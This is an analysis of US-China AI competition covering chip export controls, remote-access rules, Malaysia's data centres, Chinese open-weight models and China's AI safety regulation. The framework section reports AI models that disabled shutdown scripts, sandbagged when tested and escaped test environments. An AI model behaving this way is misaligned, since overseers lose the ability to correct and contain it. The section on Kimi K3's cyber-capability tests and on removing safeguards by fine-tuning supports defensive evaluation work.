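Far fewer chips reached Chinese companies than were approved for sale. The records, dated 11 May, mark the sales as approved but not shipped. In July, Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing had since begun issuing its own import licences, but made companies keep most of their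 allowance outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Around that time, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The $2.4 billion is too little to have paid for all 600,000 chips, because that would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

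On 20 November, Bessent attributed the shortfall to a "paucity of orders" from companies trying to build up China's own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. But demand for computing in China is growing, and a company that cannot get an import licence has little reason to order. The weak orders therefore reflect Beijing's policy more than what Chinese engineers want. China is accepting less computing power now in the hope of depending less on the United States later. This policy also makes American chips less useful to Washington as a bargaining tool.

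### The dispute inside the administration

Trump's advisers disagree about how strictly to enforce the controls. Their main dispute is over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence of this. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Bessent confronted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the White House Situation Room in November about why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, which restricts exports to companies that the government considers a security risk. The Commerce Department denies that the exchange took place. It had not added any companies to the list in more than a year.

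On 13 November Bessent publicly criticised Lutnick's Commerce Department, saying that Trump wanted China to receive nothing "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). The H200 is better than the H100, and the department had approved hundreds of thousands of H200s and their AMD equivalents. A week later Bessent described the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy and said the whole administration was following Trump's instructions.

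Lutnick reportedly resisted three requests from Trump for tighter controls because he feared a trade war. Trump said he understood "both sides of it", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule that Commerce announced on 16 November, which also limits the chips Chinese companies can rent abroad. But *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. How much the rule protects the American lead therefore depends largely on an official who reportedly resisted tighter controls.

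### Talking from in front

Bessent leads the AI talks with China and has also been the cabinet's most public advocate of strict chip controls. Unlike him, people such as Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to cheat and reject talks altogether. In May he told CNBC that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that he did not think there would be any AI talks if China were ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He wanted to base the rules on American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". In November he still called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but saw no conflict between competing and keeping humans in charge of weapons.

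Bessent may be right about the talks held so far. A country that is behind has more to learn from an exchange on testing, and more reason to want early warning of what the leader's models can do. But China may be less willing to accept limits on development. Kimmel points out that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and thinks it may treat AI the same way. If so, an American lead could bring Chinese officials into talks but also stop them from agreeing to any cap on what their companies build. That would be a bigger problem for someone who wants a joint pause than for someone who wants only an incident channel.

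### Whether a lead makes anyone safer

A lead in AI gives a country time for safety work only if its companies slow down. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that a government may value being ahead too much to give up any of its lead for safety. Competition among American companies also discourages them from slowing down. OpenAI could lose its place to close rivals such as Anthropic and Google within months, even if every Chinese company were two years behind. Washington would therefore have to make all the leading American companies slow down together.

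Cheaper safety measures might make it unnecessary to choose between speed and care. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, estimates the cost of laws such as California's SB 53. These laws require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. The essay estimates that the testing would cost about $25 million, at most 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies thought staff time and delays would bring the total to about 1%. Outside audits and checks on where chips are might add another 1%.

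According to the essay, the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which equates to a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of that ratio adds the same amount of time to the lead, the essay's figures imply the following:

| Policy | US computing power as a multiple of China's | Effect on a lead of one to two years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8 | 3 to 6 days shorter |
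| Ten rules that each add 10% | 5 | 4 to 7 months shorter |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | 2 | 8 to 17 months shorter |

On these numbers, a government that wants to stay ahead should worry far more about chip sales than about testing. Some safety rules might even help it. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and location tags on chips would expose smuggling. However, the figure for chip sales comes from a projection for a newer chip than the H200, and Beijing's import limits have kept the real effect of the H200 licences much smaller.

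The essay's argument applies only to modest rules. A six-month halt to fix a dangerous model would use up a quarter to a half of the same lead, and Aschenbrenner wanted the lead to make that kind of delay possible. According to the essay, though, most people who want a pause want a mutual one, enforced by a treaty that China would also sign. A country that needed more time than its lead allowed would therefore have to negotiate.

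### Who has promoted the race

Companies that gain from the idea of a race with China have done much to spread it. According to one account that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind. The defence suppliers Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million.

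Investors and AI companies later used the same argument against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan. That August its president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they said would help China. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

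This history is a good reason to ask for evidence from outside the industry, particularly about what China is trying to build. It doesn't refute the competition-first view, because people can profit from a true warning.

People worried about catastrophic risk also helped spread the idea. Open Philanthropy funded two research institutes whose staff and ideas influenced Biden's chip policy. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also its main funder.

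The people who talk about a race also disagree about how to win it. Amodei wants tighter chip controls so that democracies build powerful AI first. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology everywhere, and David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Even for someone who accepts that there is a race, whether to sell chips to China depends on what winning means.

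### Distrust in Beijing

Chinese critics also distrust the United States. According to Kimmel, a Chinese state media article in 2026 accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Beijing might see a training pause, or a requirement to declare computing power, as a disguised attempt to contain China. After the November chip rule, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of economic coercion and promised "necessary measures".

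The suspicion has some basis. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American side in Geneva, did some of the key work behind the 2022 chip controls, according to reporting that Transformer cites. A Chinese diplomat who heard him explain the dangers of advanced AI could reasonably have wondered whether the talks served safety or the chip controls. Amodei's strategy also combines safety with denying chips to China, and openly aims to change how authoritarian countries are governed.

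American talk of a race can weaken the Chinese officials and scholars who want more caution. In July 2025, a few days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, the Trump administration published an AI plan that began by saying the United States was in a race for "global dominance". At a meeting in Shanghai around that time, one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has studied how the idea of a race spread, fears that it could become self-fulfilling.

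Beijing can also use the charge of a blockade to dismiss any safety proposal it dislikes. The charge is much more accurate for the newest chips, which Washington does withhold, than for the H200s in Hong Kong, which Beijing itself has kept out of the mainland.

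## How far frontier AI is confined to two countries

The China-first and competition-first views disagree about diplomacy, but both assume that only two countries can build the most dangerous AI systems. At the end of 2026, the companies that train frontier models are still in those two countries, though some of the chips they use are in Malaysia. Use of the models is not confined to the two countries, because Chinese companies publish many of theirs for anyone to download.

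### Who has the chips

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. These figures are based on customs records and an estimate of the AI chips China makes for itself.

Other methods give different numbers, but all still put the United States far ahead of China. In May 2025 Epoch AI added up the performance of known clusters (groups of chips that work together as one machine) and found about three-quarters of it in the United States and 15% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses records of chip ownership, measures the chips by electrical power, and estimates China's share at about 11%.

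The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because little information about Chinese computing is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit that counts chips by their power relative to Nvidia's H100) into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. China's total would then be about 2 million, or 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for the world. If the highest smuggling estimate were right, China would have nearer 17%, and it would still be a distant second.

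Chinese production isn't closing the gap yet. Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as China's main source of AI computing power, but it expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Based on the customs figures, the rest of the world has nearly twice as much AI computing power as China. But the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database. Chips in the rest of the world are scattered among many countries and owners, and a good many probably belong to American companies, five of which own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI notes that most of the world's AI computing power probably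 doesn't go to the leading laboratories. A country's share of chips is therefore only a rough guide to whether anyone there can build a frontier model.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The number of large AI models attributed to each country depends on the threshold for "large". Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes any model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and assigns it to the country of the main organisation behind it. Training at that threshold costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a next-generation frontier model may cost $25 billion, so a country can have many models in this count without having any near the frontier.

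Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Strictly speaking, the frontier is in one country, but China belongs in the discussion because it is months behind rather than years.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, measures the gap with a method from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

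σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then asks when American models first reached the Chinese model's level. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months. DeepSeek scored about 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so on a task where DeepSeek had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

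On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag looked more like two months. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, which left little room for a gap to show. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. CAISI's result deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the scores, and developers could not have trained on the private ones. But CAISI is part of a government competing with China, and outsiders cannot check a private test.

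Stanford HAI came to a very different conclusion, that the distance between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) reports the figure behind this, a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's best model in March 2026. A lead that small is consistent with a lag of several months, because the gap in scores can be small on tests that most leading models pass, while the gap on harder tests can still take half a year to close.

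Newer Chinese models have revived the argument. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and published results in which the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in October the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 or 12 points below the top closed models on that index by 4 December, perhaps because newer American models had come out. EconoTimes also cites a different index, on which Kimi had matched an American model within 93 days.

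Chinese models probably lag American ones by four to eight months, though the lag varies widely between skills. This estimate covers only released models. If American laboratories hold back their best models for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the true lag is greater.

Either end of that range is short for diplomacy. With a seven-month lag, an ability that first appeared in an American model in January would reach a Chinese one by August. The American and Chinese governments took four times as long to arrange their second round of talks. The short lag supports the China-first view in one respect, because a safety rule that left out China would not cover the most capable models for long. The lag also means that Americans usually encounter a new danger first, so most warnings sent through the planned incident channel would go from Washington to Beijing.

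### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore serve customers even when shipping them the hardware would have required a licence.

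Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether firms with operations in places like Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips this way without licences. In May 2026 BIS stated that sellers needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operated, but this guidance did not restrict renting chips.

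The clearest reported case of renting is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a company, ran Nvidia chips there for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). It is hard to establish how much Chinese laboratories depend on such arrangements.

BIS (2026) says the rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

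"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The H200 rates below 21,000, according to BIS, so reaching the threshold takes at least 570 of them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of about the same speed, so the threshold would cover training runs much smaller than that one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several buildings, because the rule adds together sites that work as a single system. The rule also applies when an operator switches existing chips from another customer to a Chinese one.

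Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The second part of the rule affects host countries whether or not they have Chinese customers. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, so an American cloud company can expand in Jakarta or São Paulo more easily than a local one can. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules.

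### What the rule means for Malaysia and other hosts

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026 alone, and projects that rely on Chinese demand are now at risk (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Even before the rule came out, a smuggling investigation had frightened lenders. Bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled (*Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

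Two days after Washington announced the rule, which changed who could use machines in Malaysia, the Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. He also asked the United States to clarify its requirements so that he could pass them on to 117 approved projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). This is strong evidence that hosting data centres does not give a developing country power over frontier AI.

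But the United States also needs Malaysia's help, because American officials cannot easily see who is using chips in Johor. They may also be missing large shipments to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

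Malaysia is considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Abungu and colleagues proposed something similar in 2023 as a safety measure. Malaysia's motive is to keep its supply of American chips, but inspectors who check for smuggled hardware could also ask what a large group of chips is training. Someone advising the ministry as it drafts the law might get that question included with little effort. This is a better opportunity for safety work in a developing country than most that existed in 2023.

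If the rule works, Chinese companies will train fewer models in Malaysia and more at home, and frontier AI will become more confined to two countries. If the rule fails, Malaysia's inspectors will matter more.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models spread much faster than data centres. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly larger, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights on 4 November.

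Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion parameters takes up four bits, the model occupies 1.5 terabytes and fits in the memory of 11 H200s. Eleven H200s are about a fiftieth of the threshold in the remote-access rule, so the rule does almost nothing to limit who uses existing Chinese models, though it can slow the training of new ones.

Chinese models appear to be popular in developing countries, though the evidence is thin. Microsoft estimated in a January 2026 report on AI adoption that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. That estimate mostly reflects use of a free chatbot, which DeepSeek could switch off, so it is weak evidence of how many Africans run or modify downloaded models. Cost is an obvious attraction for those who do. On seven of its tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4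 Pro was cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

The best public test of a Chinese model's safeguards concerns hacking. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In one of the two main exercises described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

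The other exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. A real company would be harder to break into, since the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

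Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A criminal may therefore find a weaker model more useful if the stronger one refuses to help. Stronger refusals would not fully solve the problem, since fine-tuning can remove them.

Possibly in response, Moonshot deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). How much this helps depends on how Moonshot did it. An attacker could easily undo the limit if Moonshot only trained the model to refuse, but would have to teach the model hacking skills if Moonshot had kept them out of its training.

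Chinese law may soon give officials a say in such decisions. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that month, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not restrict Kimi K3. New open-source exports of the listed technologies would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

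That licensing step could be useful for safety. If officials have to approve a release, they could also ask for a test of whether the model helps people attack hospitals or make pathogens. Nothing in the reported draft requires such a test, and a simplified process may amount to filling in a form. But the officials who could add one are in Beijing and are writing the rules now. Going to the companies one by one would be slower, because a growing number of them were reaching the open-weight frontier, according to CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Kimi model.

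Open-weight releases strengthen the case for engaging China, because Chinese companies make many of the release decisions. But the benefit of persuading Beijing to hold back a model depends on how capable the best open model from elsewhere is. If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, users would turn to a French or American one that might be only somewhat weaker.

The same releases also strengthen the case for helping other countries cope with misuse, since a hospital in Nairobi needs protection from a modified copy of Kimi K3 whatever Beijing decides about the model's successor. That help would do the most good in countries with weak cybersecurity and many valuable targets.

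### France, the Gulf states and India

France comes closest to being a third builder. The Paris company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. That is a third the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Size is a poor guide to ability, but no French model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. Mistral can clearly train large models from scratch, but without a leading model, France is more relevant to an agreement on open weights than to one on the most capable systems.

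The Gulf states have money and energy, but some rankings overstate how much AI computing power they already have. A chart from Voronoi (2025) puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Stanford HAI's figure for the entire world, and the chart lists only 188,000 chips, so each would have to match over 120 H100s. The total most likely includes unbuilt data centres.

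The models the Emirates have trained are more modest. In 2023 a government institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is 38 times the threshold in the Our World in Data count, but the model still didn't reach the frontier. K2 Think, a reasoning model that another Abu Dhabi institution released in 2025, started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, so it is better evidence that Chinese models have spread than that the Gulf has an independent builder. The November rule also restored licence requirements for chips going to a group of countries that includes the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so their future as builders depends partly on the US government.

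India has begun training its own models. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Bengaluru company Sarvam presented a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch with an emphasis on Indian languages. Kimi K3 is about 27 times as large. For now, India matters to catastrophic risk because of its many developers and planned data centres, and hardly at all as a builder of frontier models.

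None of these countries yet justifies adding a third party to talks about the most capable systems. Catching up would probably be very expensive, judging by Leicht's estimate for a group of allied democracies.

### What would change the picture

A model from Paris, Abu Dhabi or Bengaluru would undermine the two-country premise if its developers had trained it from scratch and it came within about eight months of the best American model on private tests. A modified Chinese model with the same score would instead be a reason to talk to China about model releases.

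The remote-access rule will also provide evidence of how much Chinese laboratories depend on overseas chips. If Chinese models fall further behind in the year after the February deadline, those chips were important, and the governments that host them had more influence than Malaysia's quick compliance suggests. If the lag stays at four to eight months, Chinese laboratories either can manage without the chips or still have access to them. Malaysian inspections and better trade records would help show which.

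Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best weights, either to earn more money or because Beijing applies its new licensing rules strictly. The gap between open and closed models would then probably widen, and dangerous abilities would stay with a few companies for longer. Records of which models criminals use would be just as informative. If most serious attacks relied on stolen accounts for American models, a Chinese promise to test open-weight releases would prevent little of the harm, and security at American companies would deserve more of the effort.

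## How seriously China treats AI risk at home

Talking to China reduces the risk of a catastrophe only if Chinese institutions act on what they hear. At the end of 2026, the evidence on whether they would is mixed. Xi Jinping warns in public about losing control of AI, but China's binding rules deal mostly with political content and consumer protection, and its leading developers publish much less about safety than the best American ones.

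### What leaders say

In 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its first dedicated meeting on AI development and safety since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that tests models and follows Chinese AI policy. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. Xi also called for new AI laws, systems to monitor technical risks and emergency procedures.

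Arcesati is not sure that Xi means the same thing by "controllable" as AI safety researchers do. The word is a long-standing official term that can also refer to political control. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's top theory journal described human control as including the preservation of human judgement and power. Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an official who promises it may mean protection from bioweapons, data leaks or subversive chatbots.

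In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group explains why leaders might have become more interested. While Chinese models were far behind, officials treated their safety as a distant problem and regulated applications instead. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China has more reason to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

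Chinese policy analysts have not always treated loss of control as a high priority. Some months before Xi's speech, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape human control, but rated the risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Regulators with few specialists would probably deal with other problems first if they shared that view.

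### What the 2023 rules test

China's first comprehensive rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government, as 80,000 Hours notes. In a filing, a company tells the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, how its system works and was trained. These requirements apply to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The rules don't cover models that companies use only internally, however capable they are.

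TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, set out the details of the assessment in February 2024 and listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. In another test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. None of the 31 risks is about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

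Political control was thus a large part of the purpose of these rules, but not all of it. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes information control as a central goal of these rules and of two earlier sets, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The earlier rules also protected workers scheduled by algorithms and required labels on synthetic images.

The procedure could still be useful for catastrophic risk. Chinese companies already test their models before offering them to the public, and officials can hold a service back, so adding questions about pathogens would be a small change. But a 95% refusal rate is far too low for questions whose answers could help someone kill thousands of people. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A fixed list of questions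 also can't show whether a model has hidden abilities or how much it would help a beginner.

### The safety frameworks

TC260 has also published an AI Safety Governance Framework every year since 2024. The 2025 version acknowledged that people could lose control of AI and that AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier to misuse. The framework isn't binding, but it may preview technical standards and possibly regulations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules, and keeps its influence through these yearly updates.

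The third version came out on 14 September 2026 and is much more specific. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script, did worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control. It also acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open-source models and that developers cannot then repair every copy, which is notable because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models.

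The same document makes AI innovation the first priority. Its only commitment on catastrophic risk is to study possible shared norms. Its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software, so agreeing with Beijing about "AI safety" in general could mean agreeing with its complaints about American policy.

TC260 clearly had foreign readers in mind, since the document includes a full English translation and appeared shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. But the visit probably didn't determine the date, because the committee released the framework at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

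Companies can ignore the framework without breaking any law, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed on state television, said regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). A Chinese company that needs the CAC's approval for its next chatbot has good reason to follow advice from a committee the CAC guides.

### Binding rules in 2026

The binding rules that China adopted in 2026 mostly address dangers other than catastrophe. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes two sets. The first, in force since 15 July, governs AI companions and bans virtual partners for children. According to a University of Cologne blog, a provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches a service, makes a major technical change, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These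 triggers suit a rule about emotional dependence, but a rule about catastrophe would depend on what the model can do, because a dangerous model may have very few users.

The second set, issued in April, requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects also need a review by outside experts. This is more promising for reducing catastrophic risk, because a committee could question a project before anyone trains the model. Much of the effect depends on standards that two state institutes still had to write, including standards for assessing risks and for the skills reviewers need.

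China has also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. The article promises better monitoring of risks and more safety oversight, but places no new duties on developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

The CAC enforces some of its AI rules. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the regulator penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking labelling rules. Both belong to ByteDance, so the CAC is willing to act against one of China's largest technology companies. This is weak evidence of how it would handle a dangerous model, since it is much easier to prove that a label is missing than that a model is dangerous.

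A national AI law could fill the gap. Several groups of Chinese legal scholars have proposed drafts, including one at Nanjing University in April 2026. That month two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive law, one because conditions were "not ripe". By 4 November the government was promising to speed up work on such a law, but China still had none (Caixin). A law might also do little about catastrophic risk. The Nanjing draft, for example, would ban uses such as terrorism and mass unlawful surveillance, and its high-risk category includes systems capable of "social mobilization", a long-standing concern in Chinese internet regulation.

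### Who tests Chinese models

Britain and the United States have government institutes whose own staff test advanced models. China's self-described counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). 80,000 Hours dates it to 2024, but the Carnegie Endowment, in a 2025 study of the association, says it launched in February 2025.

Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA links existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, and its Chinese name describes it as a "research network". It has limited resources, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, and much of its visible work has been bringing people together. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the Shanghai conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about weapons misuse (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). It also collected safety pledges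 from companies. Foreign scientists could learn a good deal from its members, but officials would have to go elsewhere to find out whether a new Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen.

One place to ask is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Companies register for its testing programme, CAICT tests their models in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). A company with a worrying model can choose not to register, and one that releases a model in September may wait months for the next round.

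Chinese officials acknowledge the shortage of testing. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's technical centre, said in September that China urgently needed routine professional testing of AI guardrails (CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). His centre helped write the new framework.

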